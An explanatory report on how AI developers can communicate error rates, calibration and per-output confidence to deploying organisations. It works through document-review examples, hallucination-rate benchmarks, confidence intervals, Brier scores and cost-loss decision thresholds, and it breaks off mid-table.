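# How AI developers should communicate error rates and uncertainty to deployers

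## What developers tell deployers, and the decisions it informs

AI developers publish figures on how often their models make mistakes, and some models also attach a degree of confidence to each answer. Organisations use these figures to decide whether to adopt a model, which tasks to give it and how closely to check its work. Statisticians, psychologists of risk and makers of drug labels faced the problem of how best to state such figures long before AI companies did. The figures should help an organisation rely on a model for each kind of work about as much as the model's performance on that work warrants.

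Suppose a law firm needs to find which of 10,000 client documents are relevant to a lawsuit. It pays for access to a language model, writes instructions on what counts as relevant, and has the model label every document "relevant" or "not relevant". The developer is the company that trained the model and supplies it to others. The deployer is the law firm, which uses the model in its own work. The users are the lawyers who read the labels and act on them, though in other settings they might be the deployer's customers.

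Often another company sits between the developer and the deployer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the flow of information under the European Union's AI Act when an employer screens job applicants. The model's provider informs a second company, which builds the screening software. That company gives instructions to the employer's human resources department, which must be able to explain its decisions to applicants. A figure can get lost at any of these steps. Many law firms would likewise buy finished review software and never deal with the model's developer.

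### Who knows what

Developers test their models on large sets of questions with known answers, and they see many more results than they publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists performance on internal evaluations among the things developers know and often keep to themselves. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that designers are also best placed to work out a system's "error profile", meaning its rates of false positives and false negatives for the whole population and for important subgroups. For socially important uses, they would require designers to calculate this profile and deployers to obtain and disclose it. They concede that designers can often compute error rates only on the data they have, frequently the training or test data, and that those rates may not hold for the cases that matter.

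The firm has the documents, knows what the lawsuit is about, and can put a rough price on a missed document and on an hour of a lawyer's time. Developers and deployers therefore each lack information the other has, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA observed in *Information Flow* (2024). An employer may not know whether the data behind a hiring tool resembles its own applicants, while a developer that knows little about how customers use its product may make inaccurate claims about it or leave out limitations.

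One document review illustrates how much depends on the deployer's side. The law firm Redgrave compared a generative AI tool with an older process on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. In the older process, a machine-learning tool selected documents and junior contract lawyers decided which were relevant. To set the standard for the comparison, an expert read 1,000 randomly drawn documents and found 7.3% of them relevant. Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. The AI tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents (its recall), and 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant (its precision). The older process had a recall of 64.4% and a precision of 39.2%.

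In the example of 10,000 documents, the AI tool would miss about 90 of the 730 relevant documents and wrongly pick out about 1,600 others. The older process would miss about 260 and wrongly pick out about 730. If every mistake counts the same, the older process is better, with roughly 990 errors against 1,690. A firm that fears a court's penalty for withholding evidence may still prefer the AI tool. The developer cannot make that decision for the firm, because it does not know how much harm a missed document would do.

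The two recall figures were also not comparable, which is Cormack and Grossman's main point, because people had filtered the results of one process and not the other. When the contract lawyers had the final say on the AI tool's selections as well, the tool's recall fell from 88% to 59.5%, because the lawyers threw out many documents that the expert would have kept. (They had rejected 34% of the documents the expert thought relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents they thought relevant.) All this comes from a single lawsuit and a single set of instructions to the AI, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But the tool and the documents stayed the same, so the drop of almost thirty points came from the review arrangement, which a deployer chooses.

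Developers' contracts make deployers responsible for evaluating outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to evaluate whether outputs suit its use, including where human review is appropriate, and to warn its users not to rely on factual assertions without checking them independently. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement makes the customer "solely responsible" for evaluating the accuracy of output for its use case. Neither company guarantees accuracy, and both cap their liability, with some exceptions, at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months.

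A general warning doesn't give customers the information they need to evaluate a model, though there is a fair argument for making them responsible for the evaluation, since they know their own cases. Lawyers who followed the warning to the letter would check every label, whether the model was wrong once in ten documents or once in ten thousand.

### Two decisions

The firm decides once, for all 10,000 documents, whether to use the model, for which tasks, and with how much human review. It will probably want to revisit this standing decision when the developer releases a new version. For each output, a lawyer also decides whether to accept the label, check it or discard it.

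Figures about groups of cases could inform the standing decision. The simplest is the overall error rate, the share of wrong outputs across a stated set of cases. It helps most when the test cases resemble the firm's own documents and when the developer reports missed documents separately from false alarms. Developers publish such figures in model cards, which describe a model's intended use, test results and limits.

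An overall error rate of 10% is of almost no use to a lawyer reviewing one particular document, because the same 10% applies to every document. She needs per-case confidence, which is a stated probability that one particular output is right, or a verbal equivalent such as "very likely". A system can also act on low confidence by abstaining, meaning that the model declines to answer or the system passes the document to a person.

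A rule such as "a lawyer reads every document on which the model's confidence is below 90%" involves both decisions, because the firm adopts it once and then applies it to thousands of individual cases. Before adopting it, the firm needs evidence about the confidence scores, starting with whether they are calibrated.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose the model gives 95% confidence to 8,000 of its labels and 70% to the other 2,000. If it is calibrated, about 400 labels in the first group and 600 in the second are wrong, for an overall error rate of about 10%. If 1,000 labels in the second group turned out to be wrong, the model would be overconfident there, since it was right only half the time.

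Now imagine another model that assigns 90% confidence to every label and also gets 1,000 wrong. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which documents to read. It lacks resolution, the degree to which a confidence signal separates cases with high error rates from cases with low ones. Accuracy is separate from both calibration and resolution. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán et al., 2021) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated by always giving the average frequency of each outcome, without making any useful predictions.

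They also describe how miscalibration affects a rule like the firm's. In their example, a diagnostic system hands a patient's case to a doctor whenever it estimates a chance of error above 5%. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, and an overconfident one lets unreliable diagnoses through. How much a good confidence signal saves depends on the costs of checking and of error.

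### Reliance, and four things a study can measure

A user over-relies on a model by accepting a wrong output and under-relies by rejecting a right one. Appropriate reliance means accepting the right outputs and rejecting or checking the wrong ones. No user can do this perfectly without already knowing the answers, so in practice the term describes how well users match their acceptance and checking to the chance of error. A firm may reasonably choose to let some errors stand because finding them would cost more than the errors themselves.

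Researchers disagree on how to score reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten counted following correct advice as appropriate reliance and following incorrect advice as over-reliance. This method credits a lawyer with appropriate reliance even if they had already reached the right answer on their own. Another ten therefore looked at cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed, and asked whether the person changed a wrong answer to a right one or kept a right answer despite wrong advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that don't score reliance and instead test whether a person and an AI together decide more accurately than the person alone.

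The 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* sorts the effects of communicating uncertainty into understanding, emotion, trust and decision-making. For a developer's figures, it helps to set emotion aside and to separate whether decisions change from whether they improve, which leaves four outcomes. A lawyer who learns of a 10% error rate may understand it and expect about 1,000 wrong labels in 10,000. She may trust the model less, and she may open more documents. Her decisions may also improve, so that the firm misses fewer relevant documents for the same hours of work.

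Some readers don't understand the probabilities they are given. Bhatt and colleagues cite a survey in which a fifth of German and American respondents could not pick the largest risk out of 1%, 5% and 10%. People's trust in a model can also become more accurate without their decisions improving. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which showing a model's confidence brought people's trust closer to the model's reliability, but was not enough on its own to improve the decisions that people and model made together.

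Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants a generic disclaimer about health advice from language models and the rest a structured account of the risks. The structured account lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident in deciding when to rely on a model. That confidence is a doubtful goal anyway, because among participants who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood language models less were more confident. The study did not measure whether participants made better decisions.

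### From individuals to organisations

The main gap in the evidence is that most experiments test individuals, often lay people, while deployers are organisations with procurement staff, engineers and contracts. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay users or crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online. Nearly half the experiments set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Twenty had participants make their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. That design is useful for measuring reliance, but a firm would have no reason to buy a model if its lawyers had to judge all 10,000 documents before seeing the model's labels.

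The standing decision gets especially little attention. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to addressing it. Its 330 online participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and on each round could hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some good and some very poor. Seeing each system's accuracy score helped people avoid the poor systems, although some of those also had high scores, but it did not make people delegate more often. Another group saw full information about a pool in which nine systems in ten were poor, and could always find one that was right 90% of the time. They delegated only about 58% of their decisions to such systems and earned around 20% less than they would have by delegating everything. Good information therefore helped people choose a system but did not stop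 them from relying on AI too little. However, these were individuals playing for small sums with a fresh choice on every round, whereas a firm's adoption decision binds many people for months.

It is hard to say whether this difference helps or hurts organisations. They have resources that a lone participant lacks, and feedback is probably the most important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser whose advice was always right, always wrong or mixed. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow the always-right adviser 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, participants followed the always-right adviser 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%. A law firm can produce its own feedback by having an expert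 read a random sample, as Redgrave did with its 1,000 documents.

But many organisations lack the staff or the bargaining power to do so. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports that public bodies buying AI often cannot evaluate the systems or negotiate effectively with large technology firms, and that vendors invoke trade secrets to resist scrutiny. In interviews for *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), researchers asked public agencies whether they had the in-house expertise to evaluate each section of a vendor's factsheet. The gap is narrower for decisions on individual outputs, since a person usually makes them, though a trained lawyer following a firm's review rules is still quite different from a crowd worker.

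Evidence on how developers should state error and uncertainty therefore has to come from several sources. Decision theory can be used to calculate what a figure would be worth to a firm that used it perfectly, which sets an upper limit on what disclosure could achieve. Experiments on risk numbers test whether readers understand one format better than another. Drug labels are the closest older case of a producer informing professionals who then decide for other people, and the evidence on them includes records of actual prescribing as well as trials of formats. Experiments with AI advice measure what people accept and reject, mostly one output at a time. Measurements of models' own confidence show whether it is informative enough to pass on, and audits of model cards show what developers publish now. Records from deploying organisations bear most directly on the standing decision, but without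 a comparison group they can seldom isolate the effect of any one figure.

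## What an overall error rate says and leaves out

Two developers with equally good models can publish very different overall error rates if they test different cases or divide the number of wrong outputs by different totals. A deployer who knows these details can often convert the published rate into one that fits its own work.

### The denominator

Suppose a model is asked 100 factual questions. It answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 20. The wrong answers are 20% of all the questions, 25% of the 80 answers it gave, and 50% of the 40 questions it did not get right. A lawyer reading one of the model's answers needs the 25%. A firm estimating how many wrong answers to expect from a batch of questions needs the 20%. The 50% measures the model's tendency to guess instead of declining, and is of little use to either of them without the model's accuracy.

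AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, reports the 50% kind of figure as its "hallucination rate". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. Models get no search tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident. A grading model then sorts each reply into correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the rate is:

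hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still uses this formula, with a question set revised in October 2026. On that set, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) adds rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

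Anyone who knows a model's accuracy can convert the rate to the other denominators. The table shows the converted rates for five models, ignoring partly correct answers. The accuracy for Opus 5.5 is an estimate from its net score, and the last two rows come from the original 2025 test.

| Model | Correct | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
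| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |

Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's, and Jackson and colleagues put Haiku among the more reliable models. Haiku declined far more questions than GPT-5, but it also answered far fewer correctly, so the answers it did give were about as likely to be wrong as GPT-5's.

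The hallucination rate can rise while the number of wrong answers falls. If a model goes from 60% correct with a 50% hallucination rate to 70% correct with a 59% rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly drops from 20% to about 18%. So the increase in the rate from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra does not by itself show that the newer model gives more wrong answers.

Developers should also report an answer rate alongside the error rate. As OpenAI's 2025 paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. AA-Omniscience's net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, would give such a model zero. That score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 test.

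Some press reports have got these figures wrong. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) reports that Carbon hallucinated at a rate of 4.2% "on factual questions". Artificial Analysis reported 11% for Carbon and about 4% for Argon. Voss's wording also wrongly suggests that the rate is a share of all questions. The two mistakes happen to nearly cancel out, since Carbon got about 5% of all questions wrong. The headline of Martindale's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate, although Argon's rate was lower. The Decoder reported earlier results more accurately, explaining that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance.

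Even when the formula stays the same, the rate depends on the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the earlier question set. A month later, its rate on the new set was 4%. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the revision removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and repaired faulty ones. It is unclear which change affected the rate most.

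### Sampling error

A developer can test only some of the questions its customers might ask. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger imagined pool, and asks how far the result may lie from the model's true rate on that pool. For an observed error rate *p* on *n* independent questions,

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of *p*. If the developer repeated the test many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate.

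Suppose a model mislabels 25 of 500 test documents. Its error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about one percentage point and a 95% confidence interval from 3.1% to 6.9%. A law firm with 10,000 similar documents should therefore plan for between 310 and 690 wrong labels. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many test documents.

A figure can be based on far fewer cases than the test contains. In the document review that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed, the AI tool's recall of 87.7% is based on 73 relevant documents, of which the tool found 64. The interval around that recall is roughly 80% to 95%.

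The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. Statisticians instead use the "rule of three": after *n* tests without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For example, a model with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent tests without an error. So after 300 tests with no errors, the true rate could still be about 1%, or 100 wrong labels in the firm's 10,000. To show a rate below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 tests with no errors.

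These calculations assume independent questions, but test questions often come in groups. The reading test DROP has several questions about each passage, so a model that misreads one passage may get several answers wrong. Miller's correction increases the standard error according to how strongly scores within a group are correlated. On DROP, it roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points, and a developer would need about nine times as many questions to offset that. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose only from 0.46 to 0.51. A law firm's documents also come in groups, since emails in one thread resemble each other. If the grouping in the 500 test documents were as strong as in DROP, the interval around 5% would run from about zero to almost 11%.

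Comparing two models is harder still. If the first model makes 25 errors on 500 documents and a second makes 20, the difference is one percentage point, with a margin of error of plus or minus 2.6 points, so the test doesn't establish which model is better. Miller recommends testing both models on the same questions and comparing them question by question, which narrows the margin when both models tend to get the same questions wrong. A deployer comparing models from two developers can do this only if both developers release their results for each question. In 2024 Miller found that most tests of this sort were reported without simple error bars.

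Language models also choose their words partly at random, so a second run may give a different score. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeating the test more times reduces this uncertainty. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) reports that the average margin on a long-document test fell from 4.7 to 2.6 points after Artificial Analysis went from 10 to 25 repeats per question and updated the grading. But repeats cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, so in Miller's worked example they remove at most two thirds of the variance.

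### Case mix

A test set rarely has the same mix of cases as a deployer's own work. Suppose a model mislabels 2% of routine documents and 20% of hard ones, such as handwritten notes. If 90% of the test documents are routine, its overall error rate on the test is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%. A firm whose documents are half routine and half hard should expect an error rate of 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%. On 10,000 documents, that is 1,100 errors instead of 380.

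If the developer publishes only the 3.8%, the firm can discover this only by running its own test. If the developer publishes both rates, the firm can check a few hundred of its own documents, see what share are hard, and calculate the overall error rate to expect. The result may change which model it buys. A rival model that mislabels 4% of routine documents and 10% of hard ones has a higher error rate on the developer's test, at 4.6%, but would make fewer errors at this firm, 7% against 11%.

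Current models' error rates vary by task. On *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning about images, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 85.6% of questions involving a distance threshold. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, found no model best at everything. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5% even as overall scores rose, so a deployer that needs a model to count objects would learn little from the overall score. In Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results, the leading models in the six subject areas came from three labs.

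Reweighting can give an imprecise estimate when the test set contains few documents of one type. If 10% of 500 test documents are hard, the 20% error rate on them is based on 10 errors in 50 documents, and its interval runs from about 9% to 31%. The firm's estimate of 11% then has an interval of roughly 5% to 17%. A developer that tested 250 documents of each type would narrow this to about 8% to 14% without labelling any more documents. It would have to publish the two rates separately, because an average over that artificial mix would mean very little.

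Deployers must also be able to recognise the categories in advance. A firm can tell whether a document is handwritten, but it may not be able to tell whether the developer's graders would have called it "difficult".

Distribution shift, a difference between the cases in the test and those in use, is a more serious problem. Reweighting corrects only for shift in the proportions of each type, so it works only if the model errs as often on the firm's handwritten notes as on the developer's. If the developer tested clean scans and the firm has faded photocopies, the error rate on handwriting might be 35%, which would bring the firm's total to 18.5%. The firm could not discover this by reweighting the published rates, and it would have no rate to weight for a type of document missing from the test.

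A deployer can find out how well a model does on its own work by testing it there. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of model capabilities. Many firms could accept a lower standard, and a capability index isn't meant to predict error rates on one organisation's work. But Epoch would have had trouble learning from any published score that the models fell short of its standard.

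Sometimes the model changes too. Many companies host models whose weights anyone can download, and some compress them or cap the length of their output to save money. Artificial Analysis tested 103 hosted versions and found that 24 scored below its own copy of the same model by more than chance would explain. A developer's error rate may not apply to those versions.

### Answers, steps and tasks

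An error rate also depends on what counts as one output. Around the release of GPT-5, OpenAI measured factual errors in its models' replies to real ChatGPT traffic, both per claim and per reply. For GPT-5 with extended reasoning, 4.5% of claims were wrong, and 4.8% of replies contained at least one major wrong claim. For the older model o3, the figures were 12.7% and 22.0%. GPT-5's error rate was therefore about a third of o3's per claim, but just over a fifth per reply.

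A deployer cannot derive the per-claim error rate from the per-reply rate, or the reverse. GPT-5's replies contained seven or eight claims on average. If each claim had an independent 4.5% chance of being wrong, more than a quarter of replies would contain at least one error. The reported 4.8% is much lower because it counts only major errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same replies.

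The gap between per-step and per-task error rates grows as tasks get longer. If an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task takes 50 independent steps, it will complete the task without an error about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). To reach 95%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

The steps in a real task are rarely independent. With the same 99% accuracy per step, the share of error-free tasks could be as low as 50%, if no task contained more than one error, or as high as 99%, if all the errors fell in the same few tasks. An agent may also notice a mistake and repair it, or build on it and make it worse. A deployer that wants whole tasks done therefore needs a success rate measured on whole tasks.

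Models with the same overall error rate can also differ in consistency. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly on a single try. One always fails the same 3% of questions, while the other fails at random, whatever the question. If someone asks every question four times, the first model gets 97% of the questions right every time and the second only about 89%. Once the deployer has found the kinds of question the first model fails, it can avoid using the model for them. For the second, running each question several times and taking the most common answer would remove most of the errors.

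In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this kind of consistency with 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped in fours, each group made up of a seed question and close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, averaging 85.8%. Weaker models fell much further, one to 18.6%.

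These figures don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five models had got wrong, and chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a firm that works only with text can probably expect smaller gaps. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short of full consistency on nearly 8% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, misreads this when reporting that the model "fails nearly 8% of the time", since full consistency is a much stricter measure than the share of single answers it got wrong.

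Other errors recur when the same model is asked again. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) studied models that list and locate the objects in an image. In its object-detection images, 76% to 99% of the objects a model missed once were missing from its answers on every repeated call, so asking the same model again was a weak check. At one setting, a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 4 of its 23 errors, while a call to a different company's model exposed 14. These counts are small and come from one kind of task, but a deployer planning to run a model twice as a safeguard should first find out whether the model's errors repeat.

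### Errors that cost more than others

These calculations don't account for how much harm each error does, and the best model can depend on that. AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. By that measure, Carbon leads with 54, followed by Opus 5.5 with 48 and Argon with 46. With no penalty for wrong answers, Opus 5.5 leads because it gets the most questions right. If the penalty for a wrong answer is ten times the credit for a right one, Argon leads with about 27, Carbon gets about 12 and Opus 5.5 falls far below zero.

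Artificial Analysis' version of a legal work test created by the company Harvey grades much more harshly. It gives no credit to a piece of work with even one material hallucination, even if the work meets every grading criterion. That may suit a firm filing papers in court, where an invented precedent could undermine the rest of the document. It would be too strict for a lawyer who wants a rough first draft and will check every line.

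Even without knowing how much harm each error would do to a deployer, developers can sort errors into kinds, define each kind and publish a rate for each. In document review, the obvious kinds are missed documents and false alarms. False alarms can outnumber correct finds when relevant documents are rare. For factual answers, developers could separate major errors from minor ones, as OpenAI did, with a definition of "major" that a deployer can compare with its own. The worst errors are usually the rarest, which makes their rate hard to measure. A developer that saw none in 500 tests can say only that the rate is probably below about 0.6%, which still allows up to 60 such errors for the firm with 10,000 documents.

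## What confidence in each output is worth to a deployer

If the model gave a confidence level for each label, the law firm could check the doubtful ones and leave the rest. Weather forecasters have worked with probabilities like these for over a century, and their methods for evaluating them apply to AI almost unchanged. The firm can use these methods to calculate the most it could save if the model's probabilities are good and people act on them.

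### What makes a forecast good

In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of 2,803 experimental tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

Finley's forecasts could still have been more useful than the constant forecast. His 100 tornado warnings caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes, while the constant forecast would have missed them all. If a warning prevented all the damage, his warnings were worth issuing as long as a tornado cost more than about 3.6 times as much as acting on a warning. That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per forecast, quite possibly the first analysis of what weather forecasts are worth.

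Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) separates three meanings of "good". Consistency is the match between what forecasters believe and what they publish. Quality is the match between the forecasts and the weather. Value is the benefit to people who use the forecasts to make decisions. A developer that has measured a 40% error rate on handwritten notes, but publishes only a general warning about mistakes, falls short on consistency even though the warning is true. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Murphy calling the habit of leaving out uncertainty "an extreme form of inconsistency", which he thought generally did the greatest possible damage to quality and value.

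A forecast can have high quality and almost no value. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's remark that forecasts "possess no intrinsic value" and gain value only by influencing decisions.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of quality for probabilities comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Let *q* be the stated probability that an output is wrong, and let *y* be 1 if it turns out wrong and 0 if it turns out right. Then

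Brier score = average of (*q* − *y*)²

Lower is better. Perfect forecasts score 0, and forecasts that are always certain and always wrong score 1. (Brier's original version adds up the squared differences for both outcomes, so its values are twice as large.)

Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to publish anything except their real estimate. Suppose the true chance of error is *p* and the forecaster states *q*. The expected score is

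*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

which is lowest when *q* = *p*. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

Brier also showed that forecasters who give the same probability every day do best by giving the long-run frequency. In his example, it rained on three days out of ten. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Publishing an overall error rate of 10% is like making a constant forecast, because it effectively gives every output a 10% chance of being wrong. Its Brier score, without the doubling, is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09.

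Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Group the outputs by their stated probability of error. For each group *k*, let *w* be its share of all outputs, *q* the stated probability and *e* the error rate observed in the group, and let *ē* be the overall error rate. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *e*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*e*ₖ − *ē*)² + *ē*(1 − *ē*)

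Meteorologists call the first part reliability, although a larger value means worse calibration. The second, resolution, lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on how common errors are, so confidence signals cannot change it. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) later extended the split to every proper score.

A reliability diagram shows calibration by plotting observed frequency against stated probability, so the points for calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. Brier's paper includes a table that could be drawn this way. In a series of 85 forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave less than a 20% chance of rain, and only half the time when they gave 80% or more. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but forecasters were much too confident of rain, and Brier suggested adjusting the scale.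 He also warned that a good match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are without the number of forecasts at each level. Forecasts near 0% or 100% are generally the most useful, and a forecaster may rarely make any.

Forecasters can correct poor calibration by relabelling their probabilities. If it rains after only half of their 90% forecasts, they can change 90% to 50%. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that this correction cannot add resolution. If a model gives the same confidence to its good and bad answers, relabelling cannot separate them.

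### When an output is worth checking

The cost-loss model, which dates from the early twentieth century, links these probabilities to decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains it for weather forecasts, where a user can pay *C* for protection or risk losing *L* if bad weather comes. For a law firm, *C* is the cost of checking one label and *L* is the loss from an uncaught error.

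Suppose a label has a probability *p* of being wrong and checking catches every error. Checking costs *C* whether or not the label is wrong, and leaving it unchecked costs *pL* on average. The firm should therefore check whenever *pL* is greater than *C*, which means whenever

*p* > *C*/*L*

Suppose the firm has 10,000 documents, of which the model mislabels 1,000, and that a check costs 1 and an uncaught error costs 20. The threshold for checking a document is then a 5% chance of error. If the firm knows only the overall error rate, it has to treat every document as 10% likely to be wrong, so it should check them all, at a cost of 10,000. Checking none would cost 1,000 × 20 = 20,000.

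Now suppose the model also assigns a 2.5% chance of error to 8,000 of its labels and a 40% chance to the other 2,000, and that both figures are accurate. The first group contains 200 errors and the second 800. The firm checks only the second group. It pays 2,000 for the checks and 200 × 20 = 4,000 for the errors it misses, for a total of 6,000.

So the confidence signal saves the firm 4,000, or 40% of its bill. A signal that identified exactly the 1,000 wrong labels would cut the bill to 1,000, saving 9,000. Richardson's measure of value divides the actual saving by the largest possible saving, so the signal is worth 4,000/9,000, or about 44% as much as perfect information.

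### A better score and a higher bill

The firm can also lose money by relying on inaccurate probabilities. Suppose the model assigns the same two probabilities to the same numbers of documents, but the true error rates are 6% and 26%, perhaps because the firm's documents differ from those in the developer's test. The overall error rate is still 10%, since 480 + 520 = 1,000. If the firm trusts the stated probabilities and checks only the 2,000 doubtful labels, it pays 2,000 for checks and 480 × 20 = 9,600 for missed errors. The total is 11,600, more than it would have paid to check everything.

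| What the firm goes by | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution | Brier score | Firm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate only | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 10,000 |
| Accurate signal | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.0675 | 6,000 |
| Misstated signal | 0.0049 | 0.0064 | 0.0885 | 11,600 |

The misstated signal still has a slightly better Brier score than the overall rate alone. Its resolution outweighs its poor calibration, because the doubtful group does contain more errors. But the firm loses money on the other group, where leaving a label with a 6% chance of error unchecked costs 1.2 on average and checking it would have cost 1. Over 8,000 documents, that difference adds up to the extra 1,600.

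The Brier score and the firm's bill can move in opposite directions because the score averages over users with every possible ratio of cost to loss, *C*/*L*. Richardson shows this for weather forecasts, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show it for AI models that sort cases into two classes. A deployer's avoidable cost is what it pays beyond the cost of checking every wrong output and no others. As a fraction of *L*, this cost averages half the Brier score when all values of *C*/*L* from 0 to 1 are weighted equally.

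The misstated signal helps deployers whose *C*/*L* is between 6% and 26%, compared with using the overall rate alone. It hurts those between 2.5% and 6%, or between 26% and 40%, and makes no difference to the rest. The score improves because the gains slightly outweigh the losses on average, but this firm is worse off because its ratio is 5%. A deployer that loses 10 per error, and so has a ratio of 10%, would pay 6,800 with the misstated signal instead of 10,000.

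If the firm learned that both true rates are above its threshold, it would go back to checking everything. Recalibration would save it the extra 1,600, but the signal would then be worth nothing. Reading about 300 of the 8,000 supposedly safe documents would usually show that the 2.5% was wrong.

Correcting a language model's confidence can lower its squared error without improving decisions about which answers to review. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* when they tested correction methods across several models and kinds of shift in the data.

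### Each deployer has its own threshold

Even an accurate signal is useful only to some deployers. The table shows what three deployers would pay if they used the accurate signal from the example and each check cost 1.

| Loss from a missed error | Threshold (*C*/*L*) | Check nothing | Check the doubtful 2,000 | Check everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
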